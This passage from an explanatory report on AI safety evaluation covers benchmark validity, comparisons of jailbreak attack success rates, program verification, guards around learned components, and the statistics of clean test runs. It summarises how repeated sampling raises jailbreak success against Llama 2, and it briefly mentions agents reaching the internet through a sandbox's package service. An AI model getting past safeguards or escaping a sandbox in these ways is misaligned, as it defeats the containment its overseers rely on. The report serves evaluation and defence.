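The Stanford framework turns this into a procedure. A reader first decides whether the claim concerns a criterion or a construct, then writes the claim out precisely, and then checks whether the evidence supports it. For the last step, the brief lists five questions: whether the test covers the relevant cases, agrees with an established standard, measures the intended property, carries over to other settings, and has acceptable consequences when people use the results.

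Salaudeen and colleagues apply the framework to GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level science questions. They find that a high score mostly supports the claim that a model can answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. The claim that it can answer specialised scientific questions in general needs more evidence, such as results on other subjects and open-ended questions. The score gives little support to a claim about general reasoning.

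The brief focuses on capabilities, but people widen safety claims in the same way. Moshood and colleagues recorded high refusal rates, which support the claim that two models usually refuse a benchmark's prompts as written. A claim about reworded versions of those requests goes beyond that evidence, and "The model is safe" goes even further.

### Comparing attack success rates

Developers also use numbers to claim that one system is safer than another. In red-teaming, the usual number is the attack success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that, despite its name, this is normally the share of goals that attackers achieve, such as obtaining instructions for a phishing website, rather than the share of attacks that work. They also note that researchers differ in how many attempts they allow for each goal.

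They argue that two rates can be compared if they meet two conditions. The first is conceptual coherence, which means that it must make sense to compare the underlying quantities. A medical trial that compared two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one would fail this condition, however many patients it enrolled. The second is measurement validity, which means that each rate must be a sound estimate of its quantity.

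Huang and colleagues compared two ways to get past the safeguards of a Llama 2 model, but their comparison fails the first condition. Their own method, Generation Exploitation, scored 0.89, and Greedy Coordinate Gradient scored 0.31. For each harmful request, they drew 392 outputs with their own method and used a scoring model to pick the most promising, but they judged only one output from the other method. If each output independently has a 1 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 392 attempts is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98 per cent, so the same weakness would score 0.01 with one output and about 0.98 with 392.

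Chouldechova and colleagues then sent 160 plain requests, with no special attack, to a small Llama 2 model. They sampled 50 answers to each at a high randomness setting and counted a request as successful if at least one answer was successful. The success rate was 0.83. An earlier study had reported 0.88 for the best of 17 sophisticated attacks on that model, although it used a different judge. Llama 2 is an old model, but repeated attempts can raise the chance of at least one success on any model whose answers vary.

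A measurement can be invalid even if everyone counts attempts in the same way, because the requests themselves may be harmless. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten requests from the earlier study that supposedly broke OpenAI's rules on political activity. They found that answering one would clearly break the rules, seven were borderline, and answering the other two clearly would not. Counting all ten answers as violations would make a model look far more dangerous than it was.

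The judge, usually another AI model, can also err more on one system than on another. If α is the true success rate, the expected measured rate is:

sensitivity × α + false-alarm rate × (1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which half of all attacks on each of two systems truly succeed. The judge is right 80 per cent of the time on both, yet the measured attack success rates are 46 per cent for the first system and 60 per cent for the second. These figures imply that the judge catches 76 per cent of real successes and wrongly flags 16 per cent of failures on the first system, compared with 90 and 30 per cent on the second. The second system looks more vulnerable only because the judge makes different mistakes on it. In published results for two Claude models, changing the judge reversed their order. A rule-based judge gave attack success rates of 24 per cent for Claude Haiku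 and 40 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a judge based on ChatGPT gave 64 and 36 per cent.

Anyone who claims on these grounds that system A is safer than system B should therefore report the number of attempts per goal, where the requests came from, how success was defined, and the judge's error rate on each system.

### What precise claims leave out

Precise claims tend to be narrow, and developers can pick the ones that their systems will pass. A parent who asks whether a chatbot is safe for a child learns little from its refusal rate on 500 English prompts. A precise claim can also be irrelevant. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine defining harmful behaviour as any response that contains the word "hibiscus". Anyone could measure this perfectly, but the result would not matter.

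All of this is true, but vague wording doesn't answer the parent's question either, and it makes it harder to see that nobody has. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the Stanford brief, argues that an imperfect measurement can still support a narrower claim, and that a claim needs stronger evidence the further it goes beyond what was measured. A developer can make the narrow claim and list the other things people care about as not established. Bean and colleagues similarly ask benchmark authors to name the aspects they exclude. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) cites CAISI, the US government's centre for AI standards, which reminds evaluators to acknowledge the fundamental limits of measurement.

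The humanoid study mentioned above does this well. It claims that its design aims for components and methods that can meet two demanding reliability grades, and that engineers can evaluate the sensors and the safety controller by established methods. It explicitly does not claim certification for the complete robot, or a validated failure rate for the robot's own reaction to a stop signal, which accounts for most of the stopping time. Because the study states these limits, a factory owner can see which evidence is still missing.

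Such a list is useful only if its author starts from the harms people fear rather than the tests available. In its list for the sandbox, the laboratory would have to say that it has not established whether the same build would contain a more capable model, or whether a model could do damage through the packages it is allowed to download.

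## Can a proof about the design establish that the system is safe?

A claim that a system never does something needs both tests and an argument from the design, and the strongest such argument is a mathematical proof. Since the 1960s computer scientists have worked on program verification, which means proving that a program does what its specification requires. But the running system is a particular physical machine, and in the 1980s computer scientists and philosophers argued fiercely about whether a proof can establish what such a machine will do.

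### A model without a moon

On 5 October 1960, the American early-warning radar station at Thule, Greenland, reported a large group of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The people who assessed the warning doubted it, partly because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York, and nobody launched a counter-attack. The radar had detected its own signals reflected from the rising moon. Brian Cantwell Smith recounts the incident in *The Limits of Correctness* (1985) and argues that proving the warning system's program correct would not have given anyone a reason to consider the moon.

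He starts with how people build software. They first form a model, a simplified description of the part of the world that the program deals with. At Thule, the designers had not allowed for echoes from the moon. They then use the model's terms to write a specification of what the system should do and a program that sets out, step by step, how to do it. A proof of correctness shows that any system that obeys the program will satisfy the specification, so the proof can be correct even if the model leaves out something important.

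Smith wanted computer scientists to say "relative consistency" instead of "correctness", because a correctness proof shows only that two formal descriptions agree. Logicians have a precise theory of how a description relates to a model, but he knew of no theory of how a model relates to the world. Running a simulation doesn't test the model against the world, because programmers build the simulation from a model too.

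A specification can also fail to capture what its author wanted. Smith imagines a program that must split a number C into two factors, with the specification "produce A and B such that A × B = C". The programmer proves that the program meets it, enters 14, and gets 1 and 14 instead of the intended 2 and 7. If the programmer then rules out 1 as a factor, the next version may return −1 and −14, which satisfies the revised specification.

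Engineers can make a proof easier by specifying only what happens inside the machine. It is easier to prove that a controller raises the voltage on a wire than that it launches a missile only when an attack is real, but people care about when the missile launches. AI developers face the same temptation. A proof that a filter blocks every reply that a classifier scores above 0.9 could be short and correct without showing that dangerous replies score above 0.9.

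Smith still valued proofs. Writing one forces people to spell out their model, and they often find bugs while doing so. He also thought verification could handle programs of only a few hundred lines, but it can now handle longer ones. The developers of seL4, an operating system kernel (the core program that controls access to a computer's hardware), have verified all its functions. Smith's main argument does not depend on the length of the program, however, because even a much longer proof could rest on a model that omits something relevant, such as the moon.

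### Fetzer's argument and the replies

Three years later, the philosopher James Fetzer argued in *Program Verification* (1988) that a completely reliable general method of guaranteeing a program's performance by proof was "not even a theoretical possibility". He distinguished an algorithm, which is a logical structure, from a program, which is a causal model of that structure. Deduction can establish facts about an algorithm with certainty because an algorithm is abstract. But a program running on a machine is part of a physical process, and people can know what a physical process will do only from experience, which always leaves some uncertainty.

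Fetzer's main target was the computer scientist Tony Hoare, who had written that people could in principle deduce all the consequences of running a program from its text. *Can Programs Be Verified?* (2012), the University at Buffalo's reading list on the dispute, also quotes a more careful statement by Hoare. He wrote that once people have proved the program, the compiler and the hardware correct, they can predict the results with a confidence "limited only by the reliability of the electronics". That concedes much of Fetzer's point, because no one can prove that a transistor will not burn out.

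Peter Ladkin, a specialist in system safety, thinks Fetzer's argument can be refuted in a few lines. Ladkin (2019) points out in *Fetzer* that verifying a program means comparing it with a specification. If the specification is logically equivalent to "true", any behaviour satisfies it, and one step of logic proves that a real program on a real machine is correct. Verification is therefore possible in at least one case, and Ladkin says Fetzer missed this because he left specifications out of his argument.

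The counterexample refutes the claim that nobody can ever prove anything about a running program, but only because its specification requires nothing of the machine. Even a broken machine would satisfy it. Once the specification requires something useful, such as stopping within half a second, the proof depends on how the hardware behaves. Ladkin adds that a dependable system needs a check that the specification is right, which is close to Smith's point about the factors of 14.

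Lawrence Paulson, a computer scientist who wrote to the journal in 1989 about Fetzer's article, returned to it in 2025 in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*. He observes that physicists prove theorems about mathematical models of planets and black holes, and that these theorems yield accurate predictions about the real ones. By Fetzer's reasoning, none of this should give anyone confidence about the world. Paulson concludes that Fetzer's argument succeeds only against someone who thinks verification makes testing unnecessary. But physicists trust their models because of observations, so Paulson's comparison supports Fetzer's premise that knowledge of physical things depends on experience, while undermining the conclusion that proofs about them are futile.

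The logician Jon Barwise reached a similar view during the original dispute. *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (Barwise, 1989) treats program verification as applied mathematics, with the same limits as any other branch. Barwise blames much of the dispute on what he calls the Fallacy of Identification, the habit of confusing a mathematical model with the thing it represents. Engineers have good models of computers because they built the computers and understand them, but they have much poorer models of the surroundings and the users. A model of a user may need to include what she believes about the program, what she wants and whether she can use a mouse. Barwise says that modelling the solar system is easy by comparison.

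Nelson (1992), a practising programmer, took Fetzer's side of the argument further in *Deductive program verification (a practitioner's commentary)*. He held that a proof about an algorithm is irrelevant to the program based on it, because the proof relies on assumptions that real computers violate. For example, a proof may treat whole numbers as unlimited, whereas a computer that stores them in 32 bits can add 1 to 2,147,483,647 and get a large negative number. This is a good reason to reject that particular proof but not proofs in general, because the programmer can write another one about 32-bit arithmetic and then check that the computer uses it.

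Two claims still hold after these replies: no deduction from a program's text can by itself guarantee that a physical machine will behave usefully, and a proof cannot show that its own model fits the world. Fetzer's stronger conclusion, that people gain little by trying to verify programs, does not hold. Testers of CompCert, a verified compiler, found bugs in its unverified parts, and Paulson thinks the evidence suggests that testers don't find bugs in verified code. Paulson advocates verification, but Fetzer's conclusion gives no reason to expect such a pattern.

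### The proof as a conditional

Barwise describes a theorem about the physical world as an "if" statement whose first half people usually cannot prove mathematically. For a safety property, the statement has this form:

If A₁, A₂, …, Aₙ all hold of the physical system, then P holds.

A proof about the design shows that a property people want, such as "The vehicle does not hit an obstacle", holds if certain assumptions about the machine and its surroundings are true. If the proof is valid and the property fails anyway, at least one of the assumptions was false. Someone therefore has to check the assumptions against the physical system, and the proof provides a list of what to measure.

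It also shows how doubts about the assumptions add up. The probability that P fails can be no greater than the sum of the probabilities that each assumption is false:

Pr(not P) ≤ Pr(not A₁) + Pr(not A₂) + … + Pr(not Aₙ)

If a proof of P rests on five assumptions, each 99 per cent likely to be true, the probability that P fails is at most 5 per cent, even if the assumptions tend to fail together. A cautious engineer would add the probability of a mistake in the proof, since proofs about software can be long and tedious, and few people want to check them.

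The developers of seL4 still test their kernel. Paulson reports that they test code that the proof assumes is correct and kernel settings that the proof doesn't cover. They also test whether the kernel's interface to other programs is what they intended, how fast it runs and whether it works with other software. Some of these tests check an assumption of the proof, and others check properties such as speed, which the proof gives no information about because they were never part of P.

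One false assumption can make a valid argument useless. Suppose OpenAI had proved that its sandbox's network rules let traffic leave only through the package service. To conclude that agents could not reach the internet, it would also have had to assume that the service only fetched packages, and that assumption was false.

### A valid proof and a collision

The figures in the following example are invented. A learned system drives a vehicle at up to 20 metres per second, or 72 kilometres per hour. A separate guard brakes as hard as possible when an obstacle is 40 metres ahead. The designers want to prove that the vehicle always stops in time.

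During the delay between detection and braking, the vehicle travels at its original speed. It then slows at a steady rate. If v is the speed, t the delay and a the deceleration, the stopping distance is:

d = v × t + v² / (2a)

The engineers take a delay of 0.2 seconds and a deceleration of 6 metres per second squared from the design documents. The vehicle covers 4 metres before it starts to brake and about 33 metres while braking, so it stops in about 37 metres. Since 37 is less than 40, they have proved that it does not reach the obstacle.

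Someone then measures the vehicle on a wet road with a full load. The delay is 0.35 seconds, because the computer is also processing camera images, and the tyres provide a deceleration of only 4 metres per second squared. The vehicle covers 7 metres before braking and another 50 while braking, so it needs 57 metres to stop. It hits the obstacle at nearly 12 metres per second, or about 42 kilometres per hour.

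Every step of the proof is valid. Given the delay and deceleration in the documents, the vehicle would have stopped, and checking the algebra again would reveal nothing. What the proof does provide is a precise target for measurement. At 20 metres per second, the vehicle stops in time only if

20t + 200/a ≤ 40

The vehicle still stops in time with a delay of up to about 0.33 seconds if the braking is as intended, or with a deceleration as low as about 5.6 metres per second squared if the delay is as intended. An engineer can test the delay under the heaviest computing load and the brakes on the worst road within the operating conditions. This takes far less effort than staging collisions at random, and a bad result shows what to fix. The brakes matter more in this example, because the vehicle would hit the obstacle at more than 10 metres per second if only the braking were wrong, but at about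 2 if only the delay were wrong.

The formula also rests on assumptions that the designers may not have noticed. It treats the obstacle as stationary. Even with the documented delay and braking, the vehicle takes about 3.5 seconds to stop. In that time, a pedestrian walking towards it at 1 metre per second would cover about 3.5 metres, which is more than the 2.7-metre margin. The formula also assumes a level road and a sensor that detects the obstacle at 40 metres. Measuring the listed assumptions cannot reveal a missing one, just as testing the radar's components at Thule would not have revealed that the moon had been overlooked.

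Engineers can keep checking some assumptions after the vehicle goes into service. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes safety performance indicators, which are measurements that warn when a supporting claim is failing. For example, a self-driving car should stay at least a metre from pedestrians. If one car often comes closer, its sensors may be dirty, and if the whole fleet does, the design or the safety case may be flawed. The guard in the braking example could likewise record how quickly the vehicle slows at each stop and lower the speed limit when the brakes weaken.

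### Guaranteed safe AI

The most ambitious attempt to apply proofs to AI is a research programme that David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues set out in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). The programme aims to give AI systems quantitative safety guarantees using three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. A safety specification states, also mathematically, which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable proof that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model.

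The words "relative to" make this the same conditional as before, with the world model among the assumptions. The programme differs from older verification work partly in using probabilities. The world model can include a range of road surfaces, each with a probability, instead of a fixed braking rate of 6 metres per second squared. The verifier can then show that the chance of a collision on any one trip is below, say, one in a million.

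That number depends on the probabilities in the model. If the engineers collected their braking data in a dry summer, the number will be too low for January, and checking the mathematics will not reveal the mistake. Engineers can guard against this by assuming worse braking than any they have measured. The guarantee then covers more roads, but the vehicle has to drive more slowly.

World models are harder to build when an AI system deals mainly with people. A vehicle guard can treat a pedestrian as an object with a maximum speed. For an assistant that gives medical advice, the model would have to predict who believes the advice, who acts on it and what happens to them. This is Barwise's difficulty with users on a far larger scale. Smith warned that people can model some areas, such as warehouse stock, much better than those involving human intentions.

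A specification can also omit requirements or contradict itself. Smith asks what a contract for a refrigerator would have to include before a buyer could be happy with anything that satisfied it. The buyer could specify the temperature, price and volume but forget to say that the refrigerator must not fling objects across the kitchen when somebody opens the door. Human readers fill such gaps with common sense, but a verifier checks only what its specification contains. Adding more rules has risks too. Bloomfield and Rushby recall that many "expert systems" of the 1980s, which drew conclusions from large sets of rules, failed because rules that were reasonable individually could be inconsistent or incomplete together. Inconsistency is particularly dangerous in a proof, because in standard logic anything follows from a contradiction, including the conclusion that a harmful action is safe.

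In the June 2025 edition of their report, Bloomfield and Rushby call proposals for guaranteed safe AI speculative because engineers understand learned components too poorly to rule out faults in advance. This is a strong objection to any attempt to prove properties of a large neural network's internals. It is weaker against a plan in which the network only proposes an action and a verifier checks it against the world model before it is taken, because the check does not depend on how the network chose the action.

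Better tools for finding proofs would make this checking easier, but they would not show whether the world model is accurate. The programme is therefore most plausible where engineers already have good models and can state the harm precisely, as with a vehicle, a chemical plant or a power grid. Nobody knows how to write the model and specification needed to guarantee that a general-purpose assistant will do no harm.

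### Simple guards around learned components

The guards that Bloomfield and Rushby recommend require a much smaller proof. A full proof about the learned component would have to show that it behaves safely in every circumstance, whereas a guard only has to check whether the proposed action is safe in the system's current circumstances and intervene if it is not.

Their clearest example is an unmanned aircraft that is safe as long as it stays inside a block of airspace. An AI system flies it and may choose any manoeuvre. A conventional navigation system tracks its position, and a conventional guidance system takes over if the aircraft starts to leave the block. No one has to understand the AI system to trust this arrangement. The proof needs only three assumptions, all of which engineers can measure: the navigation system is accurate to within a stated distance, the override always gets control,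 and the aircraft can turn in the space that remains, even in the strongest expected wind.

The server-side check on refunds works for the same reason. In both cases a conventional component can get the facts it needs, a position or a sum of money, without relying on the learned component.

A guard can also cause harm. It makes the system more complex, and its interventions may be dangerous, as when a vehicle brakes hard on a motorway for an obstacle that isn't there. The safety case therefore has to cover the guard's failures, its false alarms and what happens after it takes over.

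### When the guard itself has to perceive

The guard in the braking example can calculate a stopping distance, but something else has to detect the obstacle 40 metres ahead. On a public road, the guard also has to distinguish a pedestrian from a shadow and a parked car from one about to pull out. Self-driving cars rely on machine learning for much of this, so a guard that uses their perception depends on the kind of component it was supposed to make unnecessary.

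In March 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian who was walking a bicycle across a road in Arizona. Its radar first registered her 5.6 seconds before the impact and classified her as a vehicle. Over the next few seconds the label changed repeatedly, among vehicle, bicycle, unknown object and something else. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that because the label kept changing, the tracking software never established her path. A guard that applied a proven rule to the software's predictions would have had no reliable path to check. The car's method of combining sensor readings was particularly poor. Manufacturers now have better methods, but Bloomfield and Rushby say no one knows how to provide assurance for those either.

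Researchers can prove that some image classifiers are robust, meaning that small changes to a picture will not change the classifier's answer. So far these proofs have worked only for relatively simple systems. Even a complete proof would not settle the more important question of whether the answer is correct, because a classifier can give the same wrong answer to every slightly altered picture of a pedestrian.

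One option is to give the guard simpler perception, such as a conventional system that detects an object straight ahead and triggers an emergency stop. Engineers may be able to verify such a guard, but it covers only some of the ways cars crash. One US study sorted 5.9 million accidents into 37 categories. Tests by the American Automobile Association found that existing emergency braking systems helped somewhat with rear-end collisions but not at all with cars coming from the side at intersections. If the brake triggers easily, the main software may also have to avoid safe manoeuvres that would set it off. Bloomfield and Rushby note a contrary view that a small set of simple guards might be enough, because whatever the cause of an accident, a car can do little in the last second except brake or swerve. Engineers would still have to show that the guards always produced the right response.

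Another approach is to use two perception systems with different designs and training data. If each misses one obstacle in 10,000 and their failures are independent, both miss the same obstacle only once in 100 million. But independence is a further assumption, and Bloomfield and Rushby see no feasible way to validate it. Some scenes are hard to interpret, so both systems may fail on them. If the second system misses just a tenth of the obstacles that the first misses, both miss one in 100,000, a thousand times the rate under independence. A second system probably still helps, but nobody can say by how much.

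Guards for language models face the same difficulty whenever the harm lies in the meaning of a message. A guard against replies that encourage self-harm has to interpret them, usually with another learned classifier. Developers can measure how often that classifier errs on a set of examples, but they have no proof that it recognises every dangerous reply.

Sometimes designers can change the task so that the guard has less to detect. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that an autonomous shuttle bus could run on its own isolated track instead of sharing a road with cars and pedestrians. The bus would then not need a sophisticated AI system to recognise them, and it could rely more on a conventional guard. The operator would have to have the fence inspected to make sure that the track stays isolated.

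## How many tests without a failure are enough?

Nobody can prove that a learned classifier will recognise every pedestrian or every dangerous reply, so developers run it many times and count the failures. Even if they find none, the failure rate could still be above zero, and how far above depends mainly on the number of trials.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance that n trials all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. With a failure rate of 1 per cent, 100 trials will all pass about 37 per cent of the time, so a clean run of 100 is weak evidence that the rate is below 1 per cent. The usual convention is to run enough trials that a system with the feared rate would pass them all at most 5 per cent of the time:

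(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). Since ln 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, this simplifies to:

n ≥ 3/p, approximately

By the same relation, the 95 per cent upper limit on the failure rate after n trials without a failure is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and Bandana Kaur, in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, credits it to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

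The exact formula requires 299 trials without a failure to put an upper limit of 1 per cent on the failure rate. The server in the first section rejected all 500 over-limit refund requests, which puts the upper limit on its failure rate at about 0.6 per cent. Showing that at least 999 in 1,000 of the packing arm's stops are quick enough requires 2,995 timed stops with none late, or about 50 hours of testing at one stop a minute.

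A 95 per cent confidence limit on the failure rate means that a system with a rate above the limit would have had at most a 5 per cent chance of completing the tests without a failure. People often misread it as a 95 per cent probability that the rate is below the limit. To get a probability about the rate itself, an assessor also has to say how plausible a low rate was before the test.

The best-known use of the rule concerns road deaths. In 2013, American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A study by the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, treated each mile as a trial and calculated how far driverless vehicles would have to travel without a death to show that they were at least as safe as human drivers. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) reports the study's result as 275 million miles, which is 3 divided by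 the human death rate. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take more than twelve years to cover that distance.

The required mileage depends on the human death rate. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the US rate since 2014 at roughly 1.1 to 1.4 deaths per 100 million miles, and at 1.4 the requirement falls from 275 million miles to 214 million. A single death during testing has a larger effect, raising the requirement from 275 million miles to 435 million. The tester then needs enough miles to make one death or none unlikely at the human rate, which replaces the 3 in the formula with 4.74. RAND also estimated that it would take about 5 billion miles to show that vehicles were 20 per cent safer than human drivers, given that some deaths would occur.

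All these figures assume that the failure rate stays constant, that the trials are independent, that the tester would notice every failure, and that the trials resemble real use. Later sections deal with the last two assumptions.

### How much a clean result should change a belief

A regulator may need to decide which of two possibilities is true, for example that a system gives dangerous answers too often or that it gives them rarely enough to be acceptable. The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a test result favors one possibility over the other. It is the probability of the result if the system is unsafe, divided by its probability if the system is safe. Multiplying the odds before the test that the system is unsafe by this ratio gives the odds after it. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio of 0.1 divides them by ten.

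Kaur applies this to AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests. Suppose an unsafe model gives a harmful answer to 0.1 per cent of such requests and a safer one to 0.05 per cent. The unsafe model would pass all 520 about 59 per cent of the time, and the safer one about 77 per cent. Dividing the first probability by the second gives a likelihood ratio of 0.77. After a perfect score, someone who began by thinking the two equally likely would lower the probability of having the unsafe model only from 50 to 44 per cent.

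The same test is much more useful when failures are more common. If the two failure rates are 1 per cent and 0.5 per cent, the unsafe model has about a 0.5 per cent chance of a clean run, against 7 per cent for the safer one. The ratio of these chances is about 0.07, so a clean run lowers the probability of having the unsafe model from 50 to about 7 per cent.

Kaur also compares a clean run with a run that contains exactly one failure. At the lower pair of rates, one failure has a ratio of 1.54, which is stronger evidence of danger than the clean run is of safety. At the higher pair, the clean run is the stronger evidence. The unsafe model should then fail about five times in 520 requests and the safer one between two and three times, so a run with exactly one failure also favours the safer model, with a ratio of about 0.15, though less strongly than a clean run does. So the result doesn't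 mean that a clean run can cancel out a failure somebody has already found.

To plan a test, a developer can work backwards from the ratio required. If p is the unsafe model's failure rate, r is the safer model's rate as a fraction of p, and τ is the required ratio, then the number of clean trials needed is:

n ≥ ln τ / ln[(1 − p) / (1 − rp)] ≈ −ln τ / [p(1 − r)]

The table gives Kaur's results for a safer model that fails half as often as the unsafe one.

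| Unsafe model's failure rate | Trials to halve the odds | Trials to cut them tenfold | Trials to cut them a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 138,629 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

Which column applies depends on how much harm a mistake would do, which the section on the whole body of evidence discusses. But each time the failure becomes ten times rarer, the test has to become about ten times larger. Kaur estimates that if a developer can run at most 100,000 trials, even a perfect score cannot halve the odds when the failure rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000.

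That boundary depends on several choices. Requiring a tenfold cut in the odds raises it to 4.6 in 100,000, while comparing the unsafe model with one that never fails lowers it to 0.7 in 100,000. The trials must also be independent and scored by a fixed rule. The budget of 100,000 trials is the most questionable choice, since software can send prompts with little effort and Anthropic searched some 481 million transcripts after its sandbox incidents. A larger budget lowers the boundary in proportion, but only if the added trials are independent, and rewording the same few requests doesn't make them so.

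Kaur does not claim that the rate of any particular danger, such as help with biological weapons, falls below the boundary, because nobody has measured those rates well. For dangers whose rates may fall below it, Kaur recommends that developers say that clean benchmark results cannot settle the matter and name the other evidence they rely on.

Developers can also count a more common event. If the scorer includes borderline replies as well as clearly dangerous ones, failures become more frequent, and the same number of trials gives more information about them. Road-safety researchers similarly count injuries instead of deaths. Someone then has to show that the common event reliably predicts the rare one.

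### What existing test suites can show

Kaur compared the sizes of eight widely used test suites with these requirements. The suites range from 250 to 2,100 items. Seven have at least the 299 needed to rule out a 1 per cent failure rate, but none has the 2,995 needed to rule out a rate of 0.1 per cent. A model with a 0.1 per cent failure rate would pass all 313 items of the StrongREJECT suite 73 per cent of the time.

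Showing that one model is safer than another takes even more tests. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference between a model that fails 1 per cent of the time and one that fails 0.5 per cent of the time, a tester needs about 3,700 prompts for each model. With only the prompts in AdvBench, the chance is 23 per cent.

These calculations use the suites' sizes and assumed failure rates, so they don't rank the suites by quality. Two of the eight don't measure harmful answers. XSTest checks whether a model refuses safe requests, and SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions about safety.

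The calculations are also generous, because they count every prompt as independent. Authors often write many prompts from one template, and a model that refuses one of them will probably refuse the others. If each family contains m prompts and the correlation between results within a family is ρ, the effective number of trials is approximately:

n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

If AdvBench's 520 prompts came in families of 25, with a correlation of 0.1 between results in the same family, they would provide about as much information as 153 independent prompts. After a run without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate would then be about 2 per cent instead of 0.6 per cent.

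Published results often lack the figures needed for this correction. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reported that four of 328 prompts produced a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. But the testers had sampled five responses to each prompt, and the card did not report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. The missing number matters more to users because they receive individual responses.

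### Why a better test can beat a larger one

A test can also provide more evidence if it better distinguishes safe systems from unsafe ones. In the first section's example, leaving a connected test machine idle over a weekend had about a 5 per cent chance of exposing the connection, while trying every known interface had a 94 per cent chance. If an offline machine always produces an empty log, the likelihood ratio of an empty log for a connected machine versus an offline one is 0.95 after an idle weekend and 0.06 after trying every interface. It would take 55 idle weekends to match one round of connection attempts, even if each weekend were an independent test.

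Kaur makes a similar comparison for red-teaming. Suppose a campaign by a team of experts has a 90 per cent chance of drawing harmful behaviour from an unsafe model and a 10 per cent chance with an acceptable one. If the campaign finds none, the likelihood ratio of unsafe to acceptable is 0.1 divided by 0.9, or 0.11. If an unsafe model fails on 0.1 per cent of benchmark prompts and an acceptable one on 0.05 per cent, a fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts without a failure to provide as much evidence. Two independent campaigns that both find no harmful behaviour bring the ratio down to 0.012.

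Now suppose the experts succeed against 90 per cent of unsafe models but also against 85 per cent of acceptable ones. Five failed campaigns would give a ratio of 0.13, slightly weaker evidence than one failed campaign by the first team. If the two success rates were equal, a failed campaign would provide no evidence. A red team's high success rate against unsafe models is therefore a poor measure of its value unless people also know how often it succeeds against acceptable ones.

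These percentages are illustrative, and real ones are hard to obtain. Testers can estimate the first by attacking a model they know to be unsafe, which the next section discusses. To estimate the second, they need a model they already have good reason to call acceptable. They also have to count a whole campaign as one trial, even when an expert sends a hundred messages, choosing each based on the last reply.

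### Giving credit for the design

RAND's calculation leaves out anything engineers knew about a vehicle before it went on the road. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) shows how to include that knowledge with a method called conservative Bayesian inference.

An ordinary Bayesian calculation starts with a prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate. Engineers rarely have grounds for such a detailed prior, and when the road test records no deaths, the details they invent can determine the answer. The conservative method requires much less detail. In the main example, an assessor is 90 per cent confident that the vehicle is at least 100 times safer than a human driver, with no more than 1.09 deaths per 10 billion miles. The assessor also accepts that no vehicle can do better than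 one death in 10¹⁵ miles, because tyres burst and engines fail.

Many prior distributions fit those two statements, and the method uses the one that gives the least confidence in the final claim. For a record without deaths, that distribution puts 90 per cent of the probability exactly at the engineers' goal and the other 10 per cent just above the human death rate. The 10 per cent goes there because, of all unacceptable vehicles, one only slightly worse than a human driver is the most likely to complete the test without a death.

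The assessor thus starts with odds of 9 to 1 that the vehicle is safe enough, and 95 per cent confidence means odds of 19 to 1. The road test only has to improve the odds by a factor of about 2.1. Because the chance of no deaths falls exponentially with distance, the mileage is the logarithm of that factor divided by the human death rate:

n ≈ ln 2.1 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 69 million miles

RAND's standard amounts to a factor of 20, whose natural logarithm is about 3, which gives the 275 million miles. An assessor who is only 10 per cent confident that the goal is met starts at odds of 1 to 9 and needs a factor of 171, or 476 million miles. Any reduction in the required mileage comes entirely from the assessor's initial belief.

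Zhao and colleagues suggest several ways to justify such a belief. A vehicle may have simple guards that engineers can verify. Simulations may add support, and records of earlier systems may show what fraction of those that passed similar checks turned out to have no safety faults.

For a car on public roads, 90 per cent confidence in a hundredfold improvement still looks hard to justify, because the guards may themselves depend on learned perception and there is little history of similar vehicles. Such confidence is more plausible for a shuttle on an isolated track.

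The 69 million miles also have to pass without a death. By the same formula, one death raises the requirement to about 1.6 billion miles. The requirement rises this much because the conservative method has to allow for the possibility that a safe vehicle would almost never kill anyone, in which case even one death is strong evidence that the vehicle is unsafe.

A change to the vehicle or its surroundings can also require more testing. Suppose a first version has driven 69 million miles without a death, and the assessor is 99 per cent sure that the next version is no worse. The new version must still drive about 19 million miles without a death. If the assessor is only 80 per cent sure, the figure rises to about 170 million.

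### When clean results come together

The 69 million figure is based on the assumption that the outcome of each mile is independent of the others. But a storm could cause a vehicle to make several mistakes in a row, and a mild season could hide its weaknesses. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) lets the assessor express some doubt about independence, using a model in which one failure may make another more likely.

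As clean tests accumulate, the assessor's guaranteed confidence therefore rises at first but can eventually fall. After enough tests, even a very safe system should have failed at least once, unless its failure rate is zero. The system may instead be unsafe, with results so strongly correlated that a run that starts without failures continues without them. For example, all the tests may have been easy, or the equipment may be missing every failure. More clean tests of the same kind don't help rule this out.

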